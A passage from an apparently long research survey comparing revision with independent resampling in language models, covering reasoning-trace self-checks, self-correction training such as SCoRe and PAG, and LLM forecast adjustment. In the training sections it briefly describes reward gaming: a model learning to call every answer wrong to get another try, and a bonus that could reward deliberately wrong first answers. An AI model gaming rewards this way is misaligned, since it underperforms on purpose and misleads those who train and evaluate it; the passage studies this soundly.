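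Independent solutions did better on both. On the contest problems, the plain request "Please re-answer" also worked better than asking the model to find problems with its previous response and improve it. When asked for self-critique, the Qwen3 models sometimes became less accurate as the chain grew. The two requests worked about equally well on programming.

Gu and colleagues then looked for the cause. Voting over the answers in a chain didn't close the gap, so the lack of a vote couldn't fully explain it. Long inputs didn't explain it either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the programming problems normally and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code placed before the question.

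Revising seems to do worse mainly because models stop exploring once they can see an earlier answer. Solutions in a chain resembled one another more than independent ones did, and the models wrote much less reasoning before the later ones. On one contest problem with the answer 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 in both its seventh and eighth solutions, which were worded almost identically. Even when the best solution in each set was chosen with an answer key, the independent solutions were more accurate, which suggests that the chains contained fewer right answers.

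The comparison matched revision and voting by number of solutions, not by tokens. The revision chains probably used fewer tokens, because the models generated less reasoning in later rounds, so the comparison favors voting. More rounds might not have helped much, though, since some chains had already stopped improving.

### Studies in which revising won or tied

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found nearly the opposite. They tested five open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. They compared three, six or nine independent attempts with the same number of steps in which the model reviewed and continued its earlier work. Revising scored higher in 43 of 45 settings, tied in one and scored lower in one. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six revision steps and 30.0% with a vote over six independent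 attempts.

The length limit may explain much of this. Each attempt or step could use at most 4,096 tokens, and contest problems often need more. An independent attempt cut off at the limit gives no answer to count. But the revision prompt began "Wait, continue your analysis", so a model could use the second step to finish the answer it had started in the first, rather than to correct it.

The results fit this explanation. Revising was ahead by an average of 19 points on the two contests but only 4.5 on the science questions, which probably need shorter solutions. The 30.0% score is also suspiciously low. *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) allowed 64,000 tokens per attempt, and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model from the same family, scored 70.7% on the same contest in a single attempt. The comparison isn't exact, because the smaller model was running as a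 reasoning model.

In one experiment, Sharma and Chopra controlled the tokens more tightly by making Qwen3-30B use the whole of each budget, from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per science question. Revising still scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher than independent attempts. But dividing 2,000 tokens among several independent attempts leaves each very short, so the same problem could recur. Their results are also not entirely consistent. In the main results, GPT-OSS-120B scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 after six steps, but it scored at most 56.7% with any of the seven ways of combining the steps that they tested. The vote over independent attempts also scored 56.7%.

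A contrary result from competitive programming is harder to explain by a length limit. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a single attempt used about 60,000 tokens and solved about 34% of the problems. With 160,000 tokens, rounds of checking and revising solved about 49%, while parallel attempts solved about 45%. Running many parallel attempts and revising each one many times worked best. The model had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so the result may not apply to models that are only prompted to revise.

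### Dividing a budget between revising and resampling

A system can also combine revising with answering again. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) start with four solutions to a question and ask the model to correct each one, or to copy it exactly if it needs no correction. The revisions run at temperature zero with a fixed prompt, so once the model copies a solution word for word, asking again would produce the same text. The system then keeps that solution's answer as a vote and uses the rest of the budget for a new attempt.

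This method can produce the right answer when the vote does not. One MATH-500 problem is to identify the curve described by the equation (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10, which is an ellipse. In a vote over 61 attempts, "circle" won by 34 to 27. In one of the solutions later revised, the model had correctly derived the equation of an ellipse but still answered "circle". In the third revision, it kept the derivation and changed the answer to "ellipse". After revisions like this, "ellipse" won by 13 votes to 5.

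Such cases weren't common enough for revision to beat voting overall. Bilal and colleagues measured computation in arithmetic operations, including those used to read the prompt and earlier solutions. At the largest budget, their method tied with voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and lost on the other two by up to 7.3 points. On MATH-500, revision turned 663 wrong answers right and 357 right answers wrong. This net gain was only enough for a tie because the computation used for revisions could have produced more votes.

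The tie also depends on the size of the budget, which allowed about 97 attempts per MATH-500 question for voting and about 16 for the mixed method. At that budget, a method can give up most of its votes and lose little accuracy. In one set of runs, quadrupling the budget raised voting's accuracy only from 83.2% to 84.0%.

Across models and tasks, the mixed method tended to do better relative to voting when the revisions had higher "net repair" (a correlation of 0.76). Net repair is the number of wrong answers fixed minus the number of right answers spoiled, divided by the number of revisions. Where it was above 0.25%, the mixed method beat voting by an average of 1.3 points. Where it was negative, voting beat the mixed method by an average of 8.7 points. The mixed method did worst with a small model and on LiveBench, a set of logic and spatial puzzles on which voting did better with all five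 models tested, by up to 20.4 points.

Two of the mixed method's largest wins, by 7.0 and 14.5 points, came from formatting, not better reasoning. A Gemma model put its final answer in the required box in about 40% of its first attempts but in nearly all of its revised ones. A clearer first prompt might have had the same effect.

### Confidence as a guide

Unlike most of these methods, which revise every answer, Jin and colleagues' CoRefine revises selectively. As the model writes, the software records the probabilities the model gives its most likely tokens. A small program trained on past attempts uses this record to decide whether to accept the answer, have the model recheck it, or have the model try a different approach. CoRefine averaged about 2.7 attempts per problem.

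Jin and colleagues emphasize that this is about 190 times fewer than a vote over 512 attempts. That is a poor baseline because the curve flattens so early, and a vote over 20 attempts is more informative. Over 12 combinations of model and contest, CoRefine's accuracy was on average within half a point of the vote of 20, and it used 32% to 95% fewer tokens. The two votes may not have used the same settings, since with one of the models, DeepSeek-8B, the vote of 512 scored lower than the vote of 20 on three of four contests.

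These results don't show that CoRefine beats voting when both use the same number of tokens. With DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024, CoRefine used about as many tokens as four attempts, but the paper doesn't compare it with a vote among four attempts. Another concern is that the results seem to include problems the program was trained on. It learned from 30% of the contest problems, and the results cover all 30 problems in each contest.

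A larger version of CoRefine revises several parallel attempts and then combines their answers. It beat the vote of 20 by an average of 2.6 points. But Jin and colleagues also tested a vote that used the model's confidence to filter and weight the same number of attempts, with no revision, and it beat the plain vote by 1.6 points. Their most striking case is DeepSeek-8B on HMMT, a hard student contest:

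| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain vote over 20 attempts | 72.6% |
| Vote over 20 attempts using confidence | 82.0% |
| CoRefine | 81.3% |
| CoRefine with parallel attempts | 82.7% |

Nearly all of the gain was available without revising anything. The confidence signal probably accounts for most of the accuracy gain here, while revising selectively saved tokens. Confidence helped less in Sharma and Chopra's experiments, where giving confident attempts more weight in a parallel vote raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.4 points. On a 30-problem contest, one problem is 3.3 points.

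### Larger models and a better use of several attempts

In *Learning to Refine*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models read four of their own independent solutions and write a final answer. They compared this method with a vote over the same four solutions, using AIME problems and models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models with 14 billion or more tended to gain more from the method than smaller ones. However, models that solved more problems were not always better at combining solutions. Qwen2.5-32B beat its own vote by 3.1 points, while a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved many more problems did 0.8 points worse than its vote.

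Writing the final answer takes a fifth call, but the extra call is unlikely to explain the whole gain. For a model that Wang and colleagues trained themselves, a fifth vote raised average accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Model size can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because Gu and colleagues found that voting did better than revision with both a 14-billion-parameter model and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A more likely explanation is that the studies gave the model different material to revise from. Four independent solutions show where the model's answers differ, while a chain of revisions mostly repeats the same idea. Models released since these studies may also be much better at judging their own work.

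### Calls, tokens, time and money

Whether revising beats answering again can depend on how researchers measure the computation used. The simplest measure is the number of calls, but calls differ in length. On the same arithmetic problems, Self-Refine's seven calls used about as many tokens as six attempts with Mirzaei's smallest model, and fewer tokens than five attempts with the largest. Counting calls therefore overstates how much computation revision used.

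Counting only the tokens a model writes has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the computation a reviser uses to read its earlier work. In best-of-N, the model read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. When Mirzaei included this reading for the smallest model on GSM8K, best-of-N's deficit grew from 7.7 points to 9.1.

Revising can take longer than voting even when it uses fewer tokens, because each revision has to wait for the one before, while independent attempts can run at once. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, CoRefine used 95% fewer tokens than a vote among 20 attempts but took 38% longer. Revising can also be faster if the software reuses the text that the model leaves unchanged. On some MATH-500 questions, Bilal and colleagues got an answer this way in a median of 78.5 seconds, compared with 176.5 for voting at equal computation and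 accuracy. But their voting system ran only four attempts at a time. With enough chips to run all the attempts at once, voting would take only as long as the slowest one.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) measures cost in dollars, the obvious choice for a paying customer. It examines whether a cheap model with extra computation can match a single answer from a stronger model without costing more. The stronger model's answer is a useful extra baseline because a customer who can afford seven calls to a small model may be able to afford one call to a better one.

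### Where a vote is no use

Voting works only when a program can compare the answers. Seven summaries of a report will all be worded differently, so none will be the most common. Without voting, the practical alternative to a critique is to pick one draft arbitrarily or have a model choose. Mirzaei accepts that critique may well beat an arbitrary pick. Self-Refine was designed largely for such open-ended tasks, where a draft can improve in many small ways.

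Measuring the improvement is harder, however. Sharma and Chopra had a model write jokes both by revising earlier attempts and by starting again each time. The independent attempts covered a wider range of subjects and the revised ones used a richer vocabulary, but neither measure shows which jokes were funnier.

Voting also can't produce an answer that none of the attempts reached. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that once fresh attempts have solved the easier problems, solving each further problem often takes exponentially more computation. Revising a single answer might work better on these harder problems, unless the model keeps repeating its first idea.

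When the second pass brings new information, a fair comparison must give the fresh attempts that information as well as equal computation. If Christina tells the model that four more friends are coming, a vote among answers to the original problem won't give her the right total, however many answers are counted. The revision should instead be compared with fresh answers to the updated problem, several of them if the computation budget allows. For computer programs, the tests that guide the revisions should also be used to choose among independent attempts.

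Gu and colleagues ran that comparison. They normally hid some of the tests for each programming problem from the models, but in one experiment they showed the model the errors from all the tests whenever its program failed, and used the same tests to pick the best of the independent programs. An error message applies to one particular program, so it helps revision more than a fresh attempt. Even so, revising only matched independent attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, and did worse for one with 7 billion.

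## Revision inside reasoning models and in training

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a trace, before it replies. The trace often reaches an answer long before it ends. On the gift-bag problem, for example, a trace might arrive at $18, continue "Wait, the 0.75 already covers the absent friends", arrive at $24, and then get $24 again by another route. Researchers can therefore observe revision without a second prompt, whose wording might bias the result.

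### What follows the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems. In each trace, another model marked every line that stated an answer or came within one trivial step of it. Human reviewers checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct.

When the models restated an answer later in a trace, it was unchanged more than 90% of the time. For most models, a wrong answer became a right one in less than 2% of these cases. The models generated 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens after the first answer, and those tokens raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also checked their answers more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B stated an answer about seven times per trace on MATH-500, the easiest set, and about four times on the harder AIME contests.

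The 2% figure understates how much checking helps, because most checks start from a right answer and have nothing to correct. Comparing the gain with the number of wrong first answers is more informative. Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 81.2% of the time and its final answers 84.7%, a net reduction in errors of about 19%. For the other seven models, the reduction was between 7% and 17%.

Kang and colleagues also tested what happens without the checks. A small program watched Qwen3-8B's trace, ended it at the first answer and had the model reply. The table compares the points lost this way with the points that checking seemed to add in complete traces:

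| Problems | First answer | Final answer | Apparent gain from checking | Loss from stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Average | 81.2% | 84.7% | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The averages agree, but the results on individual problem sets don't. Answers in OlympiadBench and MATH-500 can be formulas, so the software may have misread some correct first answers there as wrong. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number, stopping early reduced accuracy more than the complete traces would suggest. The program may sometimes have ended a trace too soon, and chance matters with only 30 problems per contest. Checking probably adds 3 or 4 points to this model's accuracy, but it uses many tokens, since stopping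 early saved 30% of them.

### Useful and useless checks

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, looked at whole traces and distinguished "rechecks", in which the model verifies a result it already has, from "rethinks", in which it changes its approach. Rechecks made up 40% to 58% of the reflective steps in Qwen3-8B's traces, and 85% to 95% of those rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

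The researchers then interrupted rechecks by inserting a statement that the result needed no further checking. Interrupting every recheck lowered three models' average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. They also tried interrupting a recheck only if most of the similar rechecks in a stored collection had been unnecessary. Average accuracy then changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points, and traces became 8% to 9% shorter. The few rechecks that find an error therefore seem to matter, and the results of similar past rechecks give some idea of which ones they will be.

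A simpler method shortens output by about as much. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, noticed that models tend to give the first word of a check a lower probability when the check only affirms what came before. They blocked the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability. This shortened the output of five models by 8% to 19% and hardly changed their accuracy.

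Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. They write in *FoE* that later solutions in a trace can lead a model away from a right first solution up to 21.2% of the time. This isn't a harm rate, because their percentages leave out every case in which both the first and later solutions were right. Their figures do give a recovery rate, with later solutions fixing 5% to 8% of wrong first solutions on AIME 2025 and 1% to 4% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

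These figures also imply that Qwen3-8B's later solutions on AIME 2025 spoiled nearly three times as many answers as they fixed, whereas Kang and colleagues found a gain of 2.9 points for the same model on the same contest. The two studies may have measured different things. A model can write a wrong second solution and still reply with its first answer, and a study would count that as harm only if it compared solutions rather than replies.

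In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) classified 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, nearly all with an automated annotator. After stating a first answer, DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing their format. Another model, QwQ, corrected none and made three correct answers wrong. Most of the checks repeated earlier working and included no analysis of why an attempt had failed.

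Chen and colleagues then cut off 62 traces after a wrong answer and told the models, with examples, to look for the cause of the failure and adjust their strategy. This fixed 43 of the 62. But all 62 answers were known to be wrong, so the instruction couldn't spoil any right ones. A fresh attempt might also have fixed many of them, and the experiment didn't test that.

Self-checking may be more useful in newer models. In traces from the more recent MiniMax-M2, it was more common when the final answer was right, which was not true of the older models. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that findings about DeepSeek-R1 apply to newer models.

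### Corrections that these counts miss

Counting only the changes made after a model's first answer misses any made before it. If a model makes an addition error in the third line of its reasoning and corrects it in the fourth, the count shows only a correct first answer.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that models correct themselves much more readily while still working on their first solution. They pointed out early errors to Qwen3-8B by inserting notes into its reasoning traces. During the first solution, the model corrected its faulty reasoning 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, it did so only about 5% of the time, and mostly changed the wording while keeping the faulty reasoning. The model wouldn't normally have these notes, so the experiment shows what it can do with help rather than what it usually does.

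*First Try Matters* can't detect these early corrections, but *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes a method that can. The researchers cut a trace at each "Wait", make the model answer immediately, and repeat this 100 times to estimate the model's chance of being right at that point. If the chance rises between one "Wait" and the next, the reasoning in between probably helped, even if no answer has appeared in the trace yet.

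d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched for a more dramatic kind of correction, the "Aha!" moment in which a model abandons a failing strategy for a better one. They collected over a million traces from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters at many points during training. Only about 6.3% of the traces contained a change of strategy, and such changes seldom went with higher accuracy. They did not become more common with training either.

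This doesn't show that changing strategy lowers accuracy, since models probably switch more often on problems they are already getting wrong. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also told the models to reconsider when their first attempt had shown high uncertainty, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points. That gain is measured against the first attempt, so we don't know whether answering afresh would have worked as well.

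The written checks may also have no effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested individual steps by slightly altering the numbers in them and making the model answer immediately. They ran this test once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the two effects on the probability of the model's original answer. For Kimi-K2.6, a recent large model, about 35% of the steps on MATH problems changed that probability by an average of half a percentage point or less.

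Some of these "decorative" steps were self-checks. In one case, the researchers altered the earlier working but left a correct check in place, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. A step's small effect on the answer doesn't prove that the model never used it. A check that repeats a calculation may have little effect because the same result appears elsewhere in the trace, and altering the earlier steps only partly solves this problem.

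A model's internal activity may also contain information about its errors that doesn't appear in the text. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to predict, from the first few tokens of reasoning, whether the answer would be right. *ChainSearch* (2026) reports that correctness can change several times within a trace and that classifiers can detect it from the model's internal activity. But the answers did not reliably improve when the researchers pushed that activity in the direction associated with correct reasoning.

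### Training on traces with more checking

Models learn more from traces full of checks, which is puzzling if the checks rarely change answers. To investigate, Kang and colleagues took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two ordinary models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, to imitate the traces in each set. Every set contained 28 million tokens, so the one with the least checking covered about twice as many problems as the one with the most (6,754 against 3,405).

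With traces written by Qwen3-8B, models trained on the most checking scored an average of 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least. Better first answers added 3.75 points and better revision only 0.3, even though the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of checking per problem. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers added 2.65 points and better revision 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it solve new ones.

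Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train reasoning models, had a similar effect. In a comparison of two models before and after this training, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later checks grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Some of the improvement in first answers could come from models making better corrections before they give a first answer. The comparison can't separate this from getting each step right the first time.

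Kang and colleagues tested whether training on more corrections teaches a model to correct itself. They varied the share of training traces that contained a correction from 0% to 100%, using the same problems each time. The Llama model's chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9%, and the Qwen model's between 3.6% and 4.6%, with no upward trend in either.

### Why imitating corrections fails

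Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had already explained much of this for models that revise after a second prompt. Their team at Google DeepMind started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which lost 11 points on a set of mathematics problems when asked to correct itself. They tried training it on its own successful corrections, and separately on wrong answers paired with right ones. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. Their alternative to all of these was a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe. The recovery and harm rates below follow from the changes they report:

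| Training | First answer | Revised answer | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

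A model trained only on successful corrections learns to treat the first answer as always wrong, so it keeps changing correct answers to wrong ones. Adding examples of correct answers left unchanged makes this less common, but the model then also corrects fewer errors. In one case, it stopped correcting errors altogether.

Another problem is that the examples contain the old model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. Kumar and colleagues found that as training went on, the model got better at correcting a stored set of the old model's answers and worse at correcting its own.

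Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch, because the model practices on answers it has just written. But simply rewarding a correct second answer didn't teach correction either. A model can earn that reward by fixing its mistakes, or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. Both strategies can score equally well on the training problems, and the model increasingly repeated its first answer.

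### Rewarding the change itself

SCoRe uses two stages of training to discourage the model from repeating its first answer. The first stage rewards a right second answer and penalizes any change in how the model writes its first answer, so the model can improve only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus equal to the change in score from the first answer to the second, multiplied by α. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

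Suppose that α is 2. A wrong answer followed by a right one then earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 points, and two right answers earn 2. Two wrong answers earn 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one earns −1. A model could therefore learn to give a wrong first answer and then correct it, since that earns more than being right twice. The mathematics results show no sign of this, as the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.4 percentage points.

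Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Most of that came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. A stricter baseline is the same model trained by reinforcement learning to answer only once, which scored 61.8% on its first answer. SCoRe's revised answers scored 2.6 points higher, a modest gain on 500 problems. Even so, SCoRe's rates give a break-even point of about 86%, compared with about 24% for the untrained model.

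Trained revision also compared better with voting than most of the prompted revision in the previous section did. An ordinary vote among 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. Both methods generate 32 solutions, but the comparison doesn't count the compute used to reread the first 16 during revision.

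### Judging before revising

Models trained with SCoRe always write a second answer. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained models to judge their first answer in writing and revise it only if they judged it wrong. Training rewards correct answers and correct judgments separately. When the researchers also counted the reward for a later answer toward the judgment before it, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because that always gave it another try.

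On MATH-500, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.2% on its first answers after this training and 65.2% after revision. With the researchers' own version of SCoRe, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.9%, no better than with plain two-answer reinforcement learning (62.1% to 64.0%). Most of the improvement was again in first answers, which scored 53.2% in the untrained model and 61.6% after training it to answer just once.

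The trained model judged its own answers fairly well but had more trouble fixing them. It accepted 91.2% of the right answers and rejected 65.8% of the wrong ones, which means it correctly rejected about 25% of all its first answers and wrongly rejected about 5.5%. Revision raised accuracy by only 3 points, so the model must have fixed between 12% and 34% of the errors it caught, depending on how many of the wrongly rejected answers it changed to wrong ones. A model this small would gain more from being able to solve the problems it gets wrong than from noticing more errors.

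Jiang and colleagues also compared this kind of revision with parallel sampling, using the same small model. A vote over 8 solutions that had each been through one round of judging and, if necessary, revision beat a vote over 32 ordinary solutions. They call this a fourfold improvement in efficiency, but that leaves out the calls needed for judging and revising. Generating and judging eight solutions takes 16 calls, and if the model rejects about 30% of them, two or three revisions bring the total to about 18. That is still only a little over half of 32, and the accuracy was higher. But the ordinary solutions came from a model trained to revise, and a model trained only to answer once might have produced better solutions to vote on.

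### Later training methods

Work in 2026 has mostly changed the examples that models train on. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. It reports that a wrong answer followed by a right one is too rare in ordinary training for a model to learn much from it, so the researchers create more such examples by pairing separate attempts.

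*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to correct mistakes while they are still producing the first answer. The model is given a solution that is right up to one faulty step and is trained to prefer a continuation that fixes the step over one that builds on it. If this works, first answers would improve, but counting changes made after the first answer would not measure that improvement.

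It is unclear whether SCoRe's bonus is necessary. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes code to reproduce a chart and then revises it. The researchers tried rewarding the first version, the improvement and the final version, and found that rewarding only the final version worked best. They first had the model practice many different revisions of the same first version, which may have kept it from simply repeating itself, even without a bonus.

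Training can also target the harm rate directly. *Know When to Stop* (2026) uses the term "answer drift" for a trace that reaches the right answer but ends on a wrong one, and its training method penalizes the stretch of reflection in which this happens. The method needs an answer key to identify those stretches, but only during training, so unlike oracle stopping, it doesn't give the model unfair help in a test.

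## Models that adjust and update forecasts

Most of the questions in the previous three sections already had answers, so experimenters could score a revision immediately. They can't score a forecast until the outcome is known, and new information may arrive before then.

### Language models in the planner's role

In an early test, Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru (2025), in *Humans vs. large language models*, had 123 people and five language models forecast retail sales. The forecasters worked from either a simple statistical forecast or a more advanced one that allowed for promotions, and they had no training or feedback. ChatGPT-4 and Bing were about as accurate as people, and ChatGPT-3.5, Bard and Llama 2 were worse, although the researchers had expected the language models to be more accurate than people. People and models both made larger errors during promotions, and the advanced forecast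 didn't reliably help either group. These models are long out of date, and the results compare them with people, not with the statistical forecasts.

Newer systems keep the statistical forecast and let a language model change it only in limited ways. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the travel company Trip.com. A general-purpose forecasting program, TimesFM, predicts daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route. An agent (a language model that uses software tools) can then multiply, add to or cap the forecast over a range of dates, or replace the figures for particular days. It can't alter past sales or the original forecast, and it must record evidence for every change. For the 2026 Spring Festival, the agent looked up the dates of the previous year's festival, found that sales then had been far below the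 new forecast, and substituted figures based on those sales.

Liao and colleagues compared the result with Prophet, a standard statistical method that also had the holiday dates. The table gives the average size of the miss over 126 days, in the paper's arbitrary sales units. The split between holidays and ordinary days follows from the averages they report:

| Days | TimesFM | After the agent's changes | Prophet |
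|---|---|---|---|
| 20 holidays | 558 | 85 | 342 |
| 106 ordinary days | 204 | 205 | 153 |
| All 126 | 260 | 186 | 183 |

The agent removed 85% of the error on holidays and left the forecasts for ordinary days almost unchanged, so there is little sign of needless changes. It only tied with Prophet overall because the TimesFM forecasts it started from were poor on ordinary days. Using Prophet for ordinary days and the agent for holidays would have cut the average miss to about 142.

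This was a fairly easy test, however. All the holiday changes the paper lists were large cuts, the kind planners also made well. The data also cover only one route.

Liao and colleagues also had the agent write notes on its past errors, and tested the notes over three ordinary weeks in January. Sales were 2.5% above the TimesFM forecast in the first week and 18% above it in the second. The notes slightly raised the agent's error in the second week, from 172 to 176, but lowered it in the third, from 93 to 60. Two comparisons are too few to tell how often such notes help.

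### Labeling the factors before changing the number

Suppose sales beat the forecast during a promotion in a rainy week. The promotion may have helped more than expected, or the rain may have done less harm. The size of the error doesn't show which, so it is hard to know what to learn from it.

*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) separates judging the effects of outside factors from deciding how much to change a forecast. A program called Chronos-2 makes a baseline forecast from past values alone. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then labels the effect each outside factor should have on that baseline, from a strong decrease through no effect to a strong increase. The language model uses these labels, and stored cases with the same labels, to decide how much to change the forecast.

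Once the outcome is known, the model receives the baseline's error and writes four alternative sets of labels. The system calculates the change to the baseline that the original set and each alternative would have produced, then picks the set whose change best matches the error. It stores the case only if that change would have made the forecast more accurate than the unchanged baseline.

The middle columns of this table show the average miss with and without the stored cases:

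| Series | Baseline | Adjusted, no stored cases | Full JudgeCast | Full JudgeCast's change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic electricity price | 2.99 | 3.10 | 2.88 | −22% |
| US regional electricity price | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.74 | −29% |
| Belgian electricity price | 10.27 | 10.84 | 9.97 | −6% |
| French electricity price | 7.56 | 8.25 | 7.41 | −6% |
| German electricity price | 9.79 | 8.56 | 8.36 | −29% |
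| Austrian electricity demand | 1,093 | 1,201 | 988 | −17% |
| Store sales | 1,311 | 1,386 | 1,197 | −29% |

The full system improved the forecasts for all seven series. Without stored cases, the average miss rose in five of them, even though the squared error fell for all five electricity prices. Squared error depends mostly on the largest misses, so the model had probably corrected some big misses while adding small errors to many forecasts that were already close, as needless changes would.

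Kwon and colleagues examined failures on the US series and found both unnecessary changes and changes in the wrong direction, though they give examples but no counts. In these cases, similar past periods had generally supported the change, so the model had little basis for avoiding the mistake. Even with hindsight, the best of the five sets of labels failed to beat the baseline in 6% to 15% of the training periods for electricity prices.

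Another problem is that the baseline didn't have the outside factors. When Kwon and colleagues gave those factors directly to Chronos-2, its squared error fell to 15.9 on the Nordic prices and 73 on the German prices, compared with 19.7 and 159 for JudgeCast. As with a model that can search the web only while revising, much of the gain came from the information, and Chronos-2 used it better than JudgeCast did.

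JudgeCast did better than Chronos-2 when the information was unreliable. After the researchers shifted the Nordic demand data by 12 hours, Chronos-2 did no better with the factors than without them (25.0 against 25.1), while JudgeCast scored 21.5. On three other datasets, the factors made Chronos-2 worse, but JudgeCast used them to cut the squared error by 3% to 7%. The case for a language model is therefore strongest where ordinary software can't use the extra information well.

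### What a good update is

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and is waiting for a committee's report. A favorable report would raise the forecast to 80%, and an unfavorable one would lower it to 40%. If the two reports are equally likely, the average new forecast is 60%, the same as the current one. If the forecaster expected the report to raise the forecast on average, the current forecast should already be higher.

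A rational forecaster cannot predict their next revision from what they already know. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) uses martingales as the standard for how forecasts should change.

A related rule is that a rational forecaster's average squared revision equals the average fall in uncertainty. The uncertainty in a forecast p can be measured as p(1 − p), which is also the Brier score that a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. In the example, uncertainty starts at 0.24 and becomes either 0.16 or 0.24, an average fall of 0.04. The forecast moves by 0.2 either way, so the average squared revision is 0.2², which is also 0.04. Revisions that are larger than this on average suggest that the forecaster is reacting to noise. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*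 (2026) applies both rules to language-model agents.

These tests don't need outcomes, so they are useful for questions that take years to settle. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) derives a way to test, from the revisions alone, whether a sequence of forecasts is calibrated. But a forecaster can pass such a test without being good, since someone who says 50% and never changes it makes no predictable revisions. A predictable revision can also be an improvement. If a forecaster's 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, good evidence will predictably lower them.

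### Predictable revisions in models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested six models on forecasting questions, debates from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the probability expressed at each step. The researchers then fitted a line:

change in probability = M × earlier probability + constant

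Under rational updating, the slope M should be zero. If M is 0.1, a forecast that starts 10 points higher tends to rise by one point more (or fall by one point less) at the next step. He et al. call a positive slope "belief entrenchment" because the model moves further toward the side it already favored. A negative slope suggests overreaction.

When a model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions and 0.103 on the Reddit debates. Chance variation in the earlier probability doesn't explain this result, because an estimate that happens to be too high tends to fall next time, which would lower the slope. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes was reliably different from zero.

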